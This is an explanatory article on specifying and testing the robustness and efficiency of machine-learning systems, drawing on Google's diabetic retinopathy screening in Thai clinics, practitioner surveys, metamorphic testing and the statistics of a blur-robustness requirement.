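# Specifying and Testing the Robustness and Efficiency of AI-Based Systems

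## What non-functional properties are and how they apply to learned components

An AI-based system is software in which at least one component learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Like all software, it has non-functional properties, which describe how it does its job. For a system that detects disease in photographs of eyes, these include how fast it works, what resources it uses and whether it works only in good conditions. Robustness and efficiency are two such properties. Robustness is how well a system stays correct when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings. Efficiency is how much time, memory, energy or money it takes to train and run the system.

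A system can be very accurate and still do badly on both robustness and efficiency. Google's screening tool for diabetic retinopathy is a well-documented case. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran the algorithm on 25,326 photographs from the Thai national screening programme. It flagged 97% of the images that called for a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. It cleared 96% of the images that did not, compared with 98% for the graders.

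Google then put the tool into 11 Thai clinics, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed the nurses who used it. Conditions were poor. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The software also ran in the cloud, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* put the upload time at 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day. (The old procedure could take ten weeks to return a result, so the tool was still a large improvement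 when it worked.)

The accuracy test could hardly have revealed either problem. It used photographs already on file, so slow clinic connections did not affect the results. It also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images because the human grader, the algorithm or both had judged them unreadable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that this may have inflated the algorithm's performance.

The system rejected these images by design. Its designers had set a quality threshold to protect accuracy, but the rejections led to repeat visits at the clinics. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google responded by changing the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. The same trade-off persisted after the Thai study. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant,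 Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of 4,537 photographs, checked after Google's system had screened more than 600,000 patients there. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases on readable photographs, but it declared 20.9% of the photographs unreadable, compared with 13.1% for specialists. For patients over 60, the system declared 32.5% unreadable.

Software can also accept images it should reject. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a different product in ten Danish general practices. The software could report that an image was of insufficient quality but never did, although human checkers found 18.6% of the photographs unreadable.

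### The learned component and the system around it

In Thailand, the internet connection caused the delay and the image-quality check caused the rejections. These are different parts of one system. The learned component is the trained model together with the data processing that feeds it. Everything else (the camera, the upload, the screen on which the nurse reads the result) is conventional equipment and software. It can make the whole system slow or unstable even when the model runs well.

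In *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, Felderer and Ramler (2021) define an "AI component" a little more broadly, as the data, the model and the framework (the software library developers use to build the model). Under any definition, a requirement has to specify what it applies to. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten engineers for *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* and point out that a non-functional requirement may concern the model, the data or the entire system. For example, an eye-disease model may easily meet a requirement to answer within two seconds, but the entire system cannot if the clinic needs a minute to upload the picture.

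A functional property concerns which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Non-functional properties are harder to define. Glinz compared the definitions then in use in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) and found no consensus, even on whether a constraint counts as a property. Part of the difficulty is that rewording a requirement can change its class. Glinz gives the example of a rule that a system shall prevent unauthorised access to customer data, which every definition in the comparison treats as non-functional. If the rule instead says that the database shall admit only users with a valid name and password, it becomes functional, though the underlying concern is the same. Glinz concluded that the way a requirement is written determines how it can be checked. A requirement stated as a number needs measurement, one that describes an action needs a review, a test or a formal proof,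 and one stated only as an adjective such as "fast" cannot be checked directly.

### Two meanings of "testing"

The people who build AI-based systems come from two fields that use the word "testing" differently. In software engineering, as Felderer and Ramler explain, testing means running a system to reveal defects. In machine learning, it means scoring a trained model on held-out data, examples that developers kept out of training. A software tester would treat one wrong output in a hundred as a defect to fix, while a machine-learning engineer would record an accuracy of 99% and might be satisfied with it.

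*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) explains why the software engineer's habit of finding and fixing individual errors transfers badly to learned models. Individual errors are tolerable in a learned model as long as the error rate stays within a set limit. Any input that the model gets wrong has many almost identical neighbours that it also gets wrong, so each further error found is worth less. Engineers also usually repair the model by training it further, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

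The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines testing broadly, as any activity that aims to reveal differences between the existing and the required behaviour of a machine-learning system. This definition covers speed and stability as well as accuracy, provided that someone has specified the required behaviour. The word "performance" also needs care, because machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean accuracy, while software engineers usually use it to mean speed.

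### Correctness, robustness and efficiency

Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that a system gets things right. For a model h, with h(x) its answer to an input x and c(x) the true answer,

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)],

where x comes from the data that the model will meet in future. Nobody has those data yet, so in practice developers estimate E by the share of right answers on a test set. The estimate is good only if the test set resembles what comes later.

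Robustness builds on correctness. Let S be the system and δ(S) the same system after a perturbation, which is a deliberate disturbance of its data, its learning program or its framework. Then

r = E(S) − E(δ(S)).

Take an invented eye-disease model:

- It grades 950 of 1,000 sharp photographs correctly, so E(S) = 0.95.
- It grades 800 of the same photographs correctly after blurring, so E(δ(S)) = 0.80 and r = 0.15.

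Since r measures a loss, a smaller r means a more robust system. A small r does not show that the system is good, because a model that gives every photograph the same grade loses no performance when the photographs are blurred. Each value of r also applies only to the disturbance used to measure it, so a heavier blur gives a different r.

The formula also doesn't define a correct answer. If a system refuses to grade a blurred photograph, it will seem less robust to a tester who counts refusals as errors than to one who excludes them. The choice of measure matters too. In the Danish study, the software detected 73.7% of the images that showed disease when all 336 images were analysed and 80.0% when the poor-quality images were excluded, so poor image quality appeared to lower detection by about six percentage points. But overall accuracy, which also counts correct answers on healthy eyes,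 did not fall. Calculated from the table Krogh and colleagues published, it was 89.3% with the poor-quality images and 88.3% without them. Both differences are uncertain because only 19 images showed disease, and removing poor photographs only roughly approximates adding disturbances to good ones.

Zhang and colleagues define efficiency, without a formula, as the speed of construction (training) or prediction (answering). A model that took weeks to train may answer in milliseconds. Their definition covers only time, while efficiency in the wider sense also includes memory, energy and money. They note that efficiency can compete with correctness, since developers who compress a large model so that it runs on a phone in reasonable time may have to give up some accuracy.

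Researchers disagree about whether robustness is a functional or a non-functional property. Zhang and colleagues list it with efficiency as non-functional, which they say follows general usage in software engineering. Ghamizi and colleagues call a requirement functional if it depends on the model's predictions, so they class robustness and correctness as functional, and efficiency and privacy as non-functional. Both positions are reasonable, and a tester can ignore the dispute because the robustness test is the same either way. The tester disturbs the system and compares its answers with the ones it should give.

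There is some evidence from conventional software that calling a requirement "non-functional" is a poor guide to how it should be tested. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, classified 530 requirements from 11 industrial specifications that companies had labelled as non-functional or quality requirements. Of these, 74.7% described what the system does, such as reacting within a certain time, and 51.5% described externally visible behaviour, for which engineers could have written ordinary system tests. The classification involved judgement. Independent raters in a pilot study agreed so poorly that the researchers rebuilt their scheme and then classified the requirements together, as a pair. More than a fifth of the 530 were functional requirements under the wrong label, which is harmful because companies tend to test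 requirements with that label less thoroughly, if they test them at all.

### How a tester recognises a wrong answer

To check an answer, testers need a source for the correct one, which they call the test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle may be a calculation by hand. For retinal photographs, it is a panel of eye specialists, who are expensive and do not always agree.

The choice of oracle, meaning how researchers establish the correct answers, can change a result substantially. In the Thai accuracy test, the specialists mostly reviewed images on which the algorithm and the human grader disagreed, plus a sample of those on which they agreed. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then estimated the results if the panel had reviewed every image. The algorithm's detection rate fell from 97% to 86% and the human graders' from 73% to 61%, so the algorithm kept its lead.

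When the correct answer is unknown or impractical to obtain, testers can instead use a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a relation might require that slightly brightening an eye photograph leave the grade unchanged. If the grade changes, the tester knows without asking a doctor that at least one of the two grades is wrong. However, a model that is wrong about both photographs in the same way passes the check. The check is also valid only if the change to the input does not affect the correct answer. If a photograph is blurred enough to hide the damage, the correct output changes from the original grade to a request for a new picture.

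To test speed, the tester needs a clock and a limit, and must decide which waiting time to report. An average hides the slow cases. If a system answers 985 of 1,000 requests in 0.2 seconds each and the other 15 in 5 seconds each, the mean is only 0.27 seconds. Engineers therefore use latency percentiles, each of which is the response time that a stated share of requests does not exceed. Here the 50th percentile (p50) is 0.2 seconds and the 99th (p99) is 5 seconds.

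Language models need one more measure because they produce an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token. A chatbot that starts writing after half a second and finishes after twenty seconds feels responsive to a person reading along, but a program that needs the complete answer has to wait the full twenty seconds.

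### Before and after deployment, and the claim of 2021

Offline testing runs the learned component on historical data before deployment, outside its application. Online testing examines it after deployment, for example by monitoring, which continually checks the running system against its requirements, or by A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why offline testing is not enough. Old data may not represent future data, and offline tests miss events such as lost data and delayed calls, like the slow uploads in Thailand. They also cannot measure how users respond.

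For Felderer and Ramler, online testing can use a real or virtual application environment. Testing in production is a narrower term for testing a deployed system on real traffic, usually a limited share of it.

Felderer and Ramler write that for AI-based systems "testing non-functional aspects has rarely been explored", citing the survey by Zhang and colleagues. They then write, without a citation or an argument, that "Especially robustness and efficiency are well suited for testing in production." The words "in production" are important, because without them the sentence would mean that robustness and efficiency are easy to test in general, which Felderer and Ramler do not believe. In the same paragraph they call robustness testing challenging, because inputs such as images and sound take so many forms and because it is hard to define oracles for adversarial disturbances, which someone designs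 to escape notice. They add that efficiency is also difficult to measure, especially where a system such as a self-driving car must decide instantly.

They also consider testing in production difficult, because real use produces inputs that nobody anticipated, and they expect finding an oracle to become much harder there. For systems that could injure people, they remark that "testing in production" may be an oxymoron, and developers would first have to decide under which conditions such tests may run.

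## Which properties are tested, and which are easiest to test

Felderer and Ramler relied on the survey by Zhang and colleagues when they wrote that non-functional testing had rarely been explored. The survey's figures support this for efficiency but not for robustness, which ranked second, after correctness.

### What researchers have studied

Zhang and colleagues found 144 papers on testing machine learning, published up to May 2019. They searched three databases, pairing terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and the names of individual properties, with the words "test" and "bug". They also followed up the related work discussed in each paper and emailed its authors to ask about anything missing. Of the 144 papers, 38.7% tested correctness, 26.8% (about 38 papers) tested robustness or security, and 12.0% tested fairness. Fewer than six papers tested each of efficiency,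 privacy and interpretability, which is how well a person can understand why a system made a decision.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues counts robustness and security together because it covers only security problems that stem from a lack of robustness, such as manipulated inputs. It also leaves out papers that prove a model's properties mathematically, so its count understates the amount of research on robustness.

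That research covered a narrow range of systems, however. In 119 of the 144 papers, the systems learned from examples with known answers, as an eye-disease model does. Only one paper tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of the research was also on offline testing. "Rarely explored" therefore fairly described testing either property in production, but not testing robustness before deployment.

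The count for efficiency is probably too low. Researchers who measure how fast a model runs usually call their work benchmarking or optimisation, so a search for "efficiency" together with "test" or "bug" would miss much of it. In 2022, Habibullah, Horkoff and their colleague Gregory Gay did a much looser search of Scopus, a large research database, for papers that mentioned both machine learning and the name of a property. They found 22,247 papers for "efficiency", 1,089 for "fairness" and 77 for "testability". They did not search for robustness.

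These numbers are upper limits, since they include any paper that calls its own algorithm efficient. For some of the less studied properties, the three researchers read samples of titles and abstracts and found that the share of relevant papers ranged from 94% for domain adaptation (using a model in a related field) to 8% or less for testability. They didn't do this for efficiency, so it is unknown how many of the 22,247 papers deal with it as a requirement. Still, the two counts are compatible, because many researchers try to make models faster but very few had studied how to test whether a system is fast enough.

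Speed is more prominent in a later review. In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba (2023) selected 69 articles from a search they began in September 2023 and found 30 requirements in them. Accuracy appeared in 53 articles, robustness in 36 and fairness in 19. "Performance", which they define as working within limits on time or throughput (the amount of work done per second), appeared in 24. Energy consumption appeared in only six and cost in five. These counts include any article that addresses a requirement, even if it only defines or improves it without testing anything.

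It is also easy to get such counts wrong, as De Martino and Palomba's search for articles shows. They first searched for general terms such as "non-functional requirements", which returned 2,571 results but only five of their 69 articles. They found nearly all the others by going through leading conferences and journals and following references. Researchers who work on robustness or speed apparently seldom use the general terms, so a search that relies on those terms will miss most of their work.

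### What engineers test

Published research may not reflect everyday practice. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source projects, including a self-driving system, a speech recogniser and a recommendation system. It identified 17 properties that the tests checked. Correctness, consistency, efficiency and resistance to corrupted training data each had tests in at least 90% of the projects. Only five of the 11 projects had tests for security and privacy.

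So efficiency was among the properties that engineers tested most widely, even though it hardly featured in the research on testing. This is most likely because they did not need new research to test it. A programmer can time a function with a few lines of code and measure a program's memory use with standard Python libraries. Researchers tend to write papers about problems that lack a method, so a low paper count can mean either that a property is easy to test or that people have neglected it.

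The location of the tests supports this explanation. On average, about 14% of the efficiency tests dealt with training, running or evaluating the model, compared with 39% of the correctness tests. Nearly a third of the efficiency tests dealt with shared utility code and infrastructure, which is conventional software that engineers have long known how to test for speed.

However, a test may not be strict. One example from Openja and colleagues runs a data-processing function and logs the time it takes, but sets no limit above which the test would fail, so someone has to read the log and decide whether the time is acceptable. Only about half of the projects tested for memory problems, such as a program never releasing memory it no longer needs. Efficiency defects also reach users. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of 329 bugs in three machine-learning frameworks, in which about 10% of the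 reported bugs concerned low efficiency. Users usually reported these bugs, and developers could take longer to fix them than other kinds.

The test code also shows that engineers check robustness in two different ways. The older way comes from conventional software, where a standard definition of robustness is functioning correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". These tests give a program a missing value or an image of the wrong shape, or make a request time out, and check that the program reports an error instead of crashing. According to Openja and colleagues, such "negative tests" made up about a quarter of all tests on average.

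The newer way to test robustness is to check whether a model still gives the right answer when its input is noisy or manipulated. Engineers wrote 92% of these tests for model training and evaluation. Developers can therefore have hundreds of tests for bad input and still know little about how the model handles a blurred photograph.

Open-source test files show only part of what engineers do, since companies also monitor systems after deployment. Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed ten engineers, who all said that they measured non-functional properties or needed to. They mentioned response time, statistical measures and user feedback as ways to do this, and found fairness and explainability (how well people can follow the reasons for an output) much harder to measure. Several complained that they had no baseline for comparison and that thorough testing cost too much. One said his team was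 "probably way behind when it comes to non-functional requirements".

The engineers disagreed about how important efficiency is for machine learning. Six measured properties of the model, and only four measured the whole system. A sample of ten people, six of them in Sweden, can illustrate practice but cannot show how common it is. Some did not know the term "non-functional requirement" until the researchers showed them a list of examples, which may have influenced their answers.

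### What 22 practitioners said they test

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026). They invited people from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large company. They asked an open question about which properties the respondents usually test, or should test, in machine-learning models, and sorted the 128 answers into 44 groups. Accuracy accounted for about 19% of the answers, and latency, bias and "inference quality" for about 6% each. Most other groups received only one or two mentions, including privacy with one and fairness with two.

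The numbers are less dramatic than the "overwhelming dominance" of predictive quality that Lewis and colleagues see in them, partly because they are shares of answers, not of people. Accuracy's 19 per cent of the 128 answers is about 24, which is more than the number of respondents, so some people must have named several measures of accuracy. Latency's 6 per cent is about eight answers. If each came from a different person, more than a third of the respondents mentioned latency. Some also named resource use or scalability, which the researchers counted separately although both affect efficiency.

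Because the question asked what people test "or should" test, an engineer could have listed latency without ever having measured it. The answers therefore show which properties practitioners think of when they consider testing, but are weaker evidence of which ones they test.

Even an easy measurement is of little use until someone has decided what result the system needs. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied how a Brazilian public-sector team handled this over the 15 months to March 2026. The team was building a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme on a government website that had received more than 60,000 of them. From 43 project documents, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work. The team had explicitly written down only 38 of these, including six of the 12 non-functional requirements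 but none of the 17 criteria for judging the project's success.

One of the requirements that surfaced late concerned efficiency. The team had developed the model on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations at once, but the servers intended for deployment had none, so the model had to work on ordinary processors. Documents from the start of the project mentioned the limits of the computing environment, but the team recognised the requirement only when it prepared for deployment. Before then, a laboratory speed test would have precisely measured the model's speed on hardware that the deployed system would not use.

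The team had the same difficulty with accuracy. One member recalled expecting "a high hit rate" but said that "we hadn't defined what that would be". Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed threshold, and no sign that anyone had evaluated the model's usefulness to the officials who would rely on it. The study covers a single project, and its first author both worked on the project and conducted the interviews. This dual role gave the researchers unusually good access to documents, but it may have made colleagues more guarded.

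### Why robustness and efficiency suit testing

Robustness and efficiency seem suited to testing in production, mainly because a tester can learn a lot about both without knowing the correct answers.

Efficiency is straightforward to test. Testers can measure time with a clock, memory with a memory counter, energy with a power meter and money from invoices, without knowing whether the system's answer was correct.

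Measurements that need no specialist are also easy to repeat. Suppose a screening service grades 10,000 photographs a day. Its software can log the response time for every photograph, while a panel of specialists might check the grades of only 100. The larger sample is especially useful for measuring rare delays. A day of real use provides 100 photographs with response times above the 99th percentile, while an offline test with 200 photographs provides only two, so one unlucky delay can change the test's result considerably.

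Real use also matters because response time depends on load. If a server handles one photograph at a time, takes 0.2 seconds for each, and receives one from each of ten clinics at the same moment, the last clinic waits two seconds, even though the model is as fast as before. Testers can simulate this before deployment, but they have to guess how many requests will arrive together, which they can measure once the system is in use.

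The argument for robustness takes more work, because calculating r, the loss of correctness under a disturbance, requires the correct answers. But a tester can instead use a metamorphic relation and compare the system with itself. Let h(x) be the answer to the original input and h(x′) the answer to a disturbed copy, and assume that the disturbance leaves the correct answer unchanged. The tester then measures how often the two answers differ:

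d = Pr[h(x) ≠ h(x′)].

The system can lose a correct answer only by changing its answer. The loss of correctness therefore cannot be larger than the rate of change:

r ≤ d.

When an answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the error rate averaged over the original and disturbed inputs is at least d/2.

Take again the invented eye-disease model from the previous section, for which r was 0.15. Suppose that a tester has no correct grades and sees only that blurring changed 180 of the 1,000 grades, so that d = 0.18. This is enough to show that blurring reduced correctness by at most 18 percentage points. It also shows that the model's average error rate over the two sets was at least 9%. (In fact it was 12.5%, the average of 5% on sharp photographs and 20% on blurred ones.)

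This is convenient to do in a deployed system. The software grades the nurse's photograph as usual and sends the result to the clinic. In the background, it blurs a copy, grades that too, and records whether the grade changed. The patient receives only the grade for the original. Testers can therefore compare grades using photographs that nurses really take.

This method works best for artificial disturbances, but a major reason for testing in production is to learn about natural ones. When a nurse photographs an eye in a dark room, the tester again needs a specialist unless the nurse also takes a well-lit photograph of the same eye for comparison. Artificial disturbances can also be poor imitations of real ones. Zhang and colleagues note that testing tools sometimes produce images so unnatural that even people cannot recognise them, and that imperfect substitutes for an oracle can produce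 many false alarms.

In production, the correct answer sometimes becomes known after the prediction. One respondent to the survey by Lewis and colleagues said that the best evidence is often what a user does, or does not do, in response to a prediction. For example, a doctor might overrule a grade after examining the patient. The respondent also said that organisations do not always collect this information.

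### Properties that are harder to test

Fairness, privacy and interpretability all lack something that makes efficiency and robustness convenient to test.

To test fairness, people first have to agree on what to measure. Zhang and colleagues found many competing definitions and no consensus. Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing the correct answers and who belongs to which group, and many systems do not record group membership.

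Comparing a system with itself can also help test for discrimination. The testing tool Themis searches for cases in which a characteristic such as gender or race affects a model's decision. Zhang and colleagues report that it found discrimination affecting as many as 77.2% of the individuals in some data sets. But a test that changes only a person's stated race will miss a model that discriminates through something associated with race, such as a postcode.

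Privacy is difficult to observe from outside. A widely used definition, differential privacy, concerns the procedure A that trains a model. Take two sets of training data, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. The procedure is private to a degree ε if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

If ε is small, including a particular person in the data barely affects the result, so the result discloses little about that person. A tester can find violations directly by running the procedure many times with and without that person's data and comparing the results statistically. Observing real traffic doesn't help, because one finished model's answers don't show how a model trained on different data would have responded.

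Interpretability depends on who is trying to understand the system. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a nurse, so a tester has to ask people. Zhang and colleagues remark that a mathematical definition of interpretability "remains elusive".

### How the argument compares with practitioners' ratings

Lewis and colleagues also asked their 22 respondents to rate, on five-point scales, how important each of 30 properties is and how difficult it is to test. The highest- and lowest-rated properties on each scale were as follows.

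| Rating | Properties |
|---|---|
| Most important | reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness, robustness |
| Least important | domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability, explainability |
| Hardest to test | resistance to malicious use, resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability, explainability |
| Easiest to test | resource utilisation, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility, time behaviour |

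The ratings agree well with the argument about efficiency, since time behaviour and resource utilisation, which includes energy use, are both among the five easiest properties to test. The other three fit the same explanation, because a tester can check whether a team can retrain a model, whether the model produces data for monitoring, and whether repeated training gives equivalent models, all without asking a specialist to grade individual photographs. "Easiest" is relative, though, because respondents rated most properties as moderately difficult or difficult to test.

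Robustness is among the five most important properties, but respondents placed it among the 20 that are neither the five easiest to test nor the five hardest. This is less favourable than Felderer and Ramler's sentence suggests, and it becomes worse if robustness is defined broadly. Lewis and colleagues define robustness as staying correct under "specified fault modes or conditions". They define resilience separately, as keeping up an acceptable service when technical problems disrupt normal operation, and they put protection against malicious use under resistance. If robustness means staying correct when anything disturbs the inputs or the surroundings, it overlaps with all three of these properties, and respondents rated resistance and resilience as the two hardest to test.

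Much of the difference is probably that testers can reproduce conditions specified in advance. A tester who knows that photographs may be blurred can blur some and compare the grades, but has no such description to follow for attackers and unexpected failures. This complicates the case for testing in production, because the main advantage of real use is that it produces conditions nobody specified. The robustness problems that production exposes best may be the ones practitioners find hardest to test.

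The ratings only partly fit the contrast with other properties. Interpretability and explainability are among the five hardest to test, as expected, but fairness and privacy are not. However, the engineers who spoke to Habibullah and Horkoff described fairness as hard to measure, so the two groups of practitioners may have had different tests in mind.

Efficiency may also be harder to test than its rating implies. Lewis and colleagues included only properties that developers can test on a learned component by itself, so the rating doesn't cover delays elsewhere in a complete system, such as those from a slow internet connection. Timing a model on an idle machine is easier than testing a whole service under heavy load. One respondent grouped load with difficult forms of robustness, writing that "stress testing under scale, adversarial inputs, or noisy data is challenging".

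With 22 respondents, small differences between ratings mean very little. If half of a random sample of this size called a property difficult, the true share in the wider population could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. This sample was also not random, because the researchers invited people from a few organisations. More than half of the respondents were unfamiliar with quality attributes (the survey's general term for such properties) or had only read about them. A different group could easily have ranked robustness among the five easiest or five hardest properties.

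The survey also measured opinions about difficulty, not the hours a test takes or the defects it misses. People may rate time behaviour as easy because they only log it and never compare it with a limit. All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering such properties during testing catches problems that would otherwise appear only in production. But they were responding to a favourable statement, which the researchers did not check against any record of problems. The researchers also did not ask respondents to compare tests before deployment with tests on real traffic, so the ratings cannot show whether either property is easier to test in production.

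## Turning a desired quality into a requirement that can be tested

In conventional software engineering, a specification defines how fast or stable a system must be. It describes the required behaviour precisely enough for a tester to judge any output. Developers usually have no such description for the main task of a learned component.

### Why learned components lack specifications

Developers use machine learning mostly for tasks that nobody can reduce to rules. The specification of a payroll program can state the correct tax for every salary, but no one can write a rule that decides whether any given image shows a rose. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that developers therefore have no specification against which to judge a model on all possible inputs.

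*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the lack of a method for specifying learned components among the main obstacles to proving AI-based systems safe. Part of the difficulty is that formal specification languages work with concepts such as "pedestrian", while a camera delivers only brightness values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that these languages do not suit this kind of input.

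In practice, the training examples take the place of the specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo et al., 2026) describes the model as a "learned specification" and notes that a system can therefore misbehave even when its code is correct. But examples are an incomplete specification. If every training photograph of a rose was taken on a sunny day, the data do not show what the model should do with a rose in the rain.

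Robustness and efficiency are easier to specify than the task itself. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts the two cases. No one knows how to state formally that a car must detect everything relevant to its driving, but robustness to small input changes has a natural mathematical form:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

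Like a time limit, this metamorphic relation does not require a definition of a rose. Both do require a number, either ε or a number of seconds, which someone has to choose and justify because mathematics cannot supply it. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) accordingly recommends stating non-functional requirements for a model as quantities with tolerances.

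### Scenarios in six parts

Software architects have long used a form that prompts people for these numbers. A quality attribute scenario describes a requirement in six parts, ending in a measure that decides whether the system meets it. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, applied the form to learned models. Their example is an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden, some of whom borrow a small, cheap device from the garden to run it. Two of the app's requirements, divided into the six parts, look like this:

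| Part | Meaning | Blurred photographs | Running on the loaned device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of stimulus | who or what causes the event | a member of the public | a visitor with a loaned device |
| Stimulus | the event | a slightly blurry photograph from any part of the garden | a photograph to identify |
| Environment | the circumstances | normal operation | normal operation |
| Artifact | the part of the system concerned | the model | the model |
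| Response | what should happen | the model identifies the flower | the model runs without errors caused by a lack of resources |
| Response measure | how to decide whether it happened | success rate equal to that for sharp photographs, according to a significance test | at most 30% of the processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space |

A developer then converts the scenario into a test. The stimulus and its source determine what data the developer has to find or make. The response and its measure determine what the test measures and what counts as passing. The test must also reproduce the environment, such as failing inputs or an unusually high rate of requests. The artifact needs no conversion, because here it is always the model.

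For the blur requirement, the developer uses ImageMagick, an image-editing program, to produce three sets of photographs with minimal, intermediate and maximum blur. In another scenario, the developer removes the red, green and blue channels one at a time and tests the model on each set, because the loaned devices sometimes lose a colour channel. This test is better grounded than the blur test because it reproduces a defect that the garden knows its devices have.

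Writing the scenario also reveals disagreements early. Brower-Sinning and colleagues give the example of stakeholders who decide that running on a weak device matters more than accuracy in all conditions. That decision affects the choice of model, so it takes less work to make before training than after.

But filling in all six parts doesn't guarantee a precise requirement. All five of the app's sample scenarios give "normal operation" as the context, without specifying how many photographs a visitor takes or what else the device is doing. "Maximum blur" also has no numeric value. One scenario requires at least 90% accuracy in every section of the garden, but includes no rule for small samples. If the model names 46 of 50 succulents correctly, its measured accuracy is 92%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83% (the one-sided 95% lower bound).

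The approach is part of MLTE (ML Test and Evaluation), an open-source process and tool for testing learned components. Developers and stakeholders record their requirements in it, and it contains a catalogue of reusable test code. Lewis and colleagues report that the catalogue has at least one example for each of the 30 properties they asked practitioners to rate.

Several teams in one organisation adopted MLTE because many of their models were failing during integration, testing or operation. They mostly build vision and prediction models for equipment used in the field. Developers and product owners reported that the process made data scientists think beyond accuracy, uncovered more requirements and caught problems during testing that would otherwise have appeared in production.

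This is weak evidence that scenarios work. Brower-Sinning and colleagues do not report how many teams took part, how many requirements the teams found or how many models failed before and after. The study had no comparison group, so any other organised discussion of requirements might have helped just as much, especially as the teams' previous requirements were very vague. The researchers were also evaluating their own approach. The feedback does make it plausible that the form is usable in practice, which matters because many data scientists have no training in writing requirements.

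### Why the blur test does not show equal accuracy

The app's blur requirement is that the model must identify blurred photographs "at rates equal to" those for sharp ones. The tester checks this with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which assesses whether one group's values tend to exceed another's, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The model presumably passes if the difference is not significant, but that result would not show that the rates are equal, because the sample may be too small to reveal a gap.

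Suppose that the model names the flower correctly in 900 of 1,000 sharp photographs and in 880 of 1,000 different, blurred photographs. The measured drop is 2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that figure) of

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014.

Dividing the drop by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.4. At the 0.05 threshold, a difference counts as significant only if z is above 1.96 in either direction, so the model passes. (When each answer is simply right or wrong, the rank-sum test gives almost the same result as this calculation.)

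The same data are compatible with a much larger loss. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is

0.02 + 1.645 × 0.014 ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 points. If the garden can accept a drop of at most 3 points, the test has not established that the model stays within it. Nor has it established that the model exceeds it. The tester needs more data, while the app's criterion has already declared success.

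A smaller test set also makes the criterion easier to pass. With 50 sharp and 50 blurred photographs, a model could name the flower correctly in 45 of the sharp ones and 38 of the blurred ones, a drop of 14 percentage points, and still pass, since z is only about 1.9. With 100,000 of each, a model whose accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.7% would fail, although no visitor would notice the difference.

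A better requirement states a permitted drop and puts the burden of proof on the model: the 95% upper bound on the loss must be below 3 points. A larger test set then helps a good model, because it narrows the uncertainty. If the measured drop stays at 2 points, the tester needs

n ≥ 1.645² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

photographs in each set, where 0.01 is the distance between the measured and the permitted drop.

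Testers can save much of this effort by blurring the same photographs that they use for the sharp set, since the comparison then no longer depends on whether one set happens to contain easier flowers. Suppose that blurring 1,000 photographs turns 25 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. The drop is again 2 points, from 900 correct answers to 880, but the standard error is now

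√(25 + 5 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0054,

and the upper bound is about 2.9 points. The model has met the requirement with 1,000 photographs. Interestingly, a significance test that takes account of the pairing would find this drop highly significant (z is about 3.7). Blurring really does harm this model, only not by more than the garden allows.

The 3 points have to come from the people who bear the consequences. A visitor who reads the wrong name of a tulip loses very little, whereas a patient with an undetected eye disease may lose their sight. The amount of blur also needs a justification, which might come from visitors' photographs or from how much blur people can see through.

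### Writing an efficiency requirement

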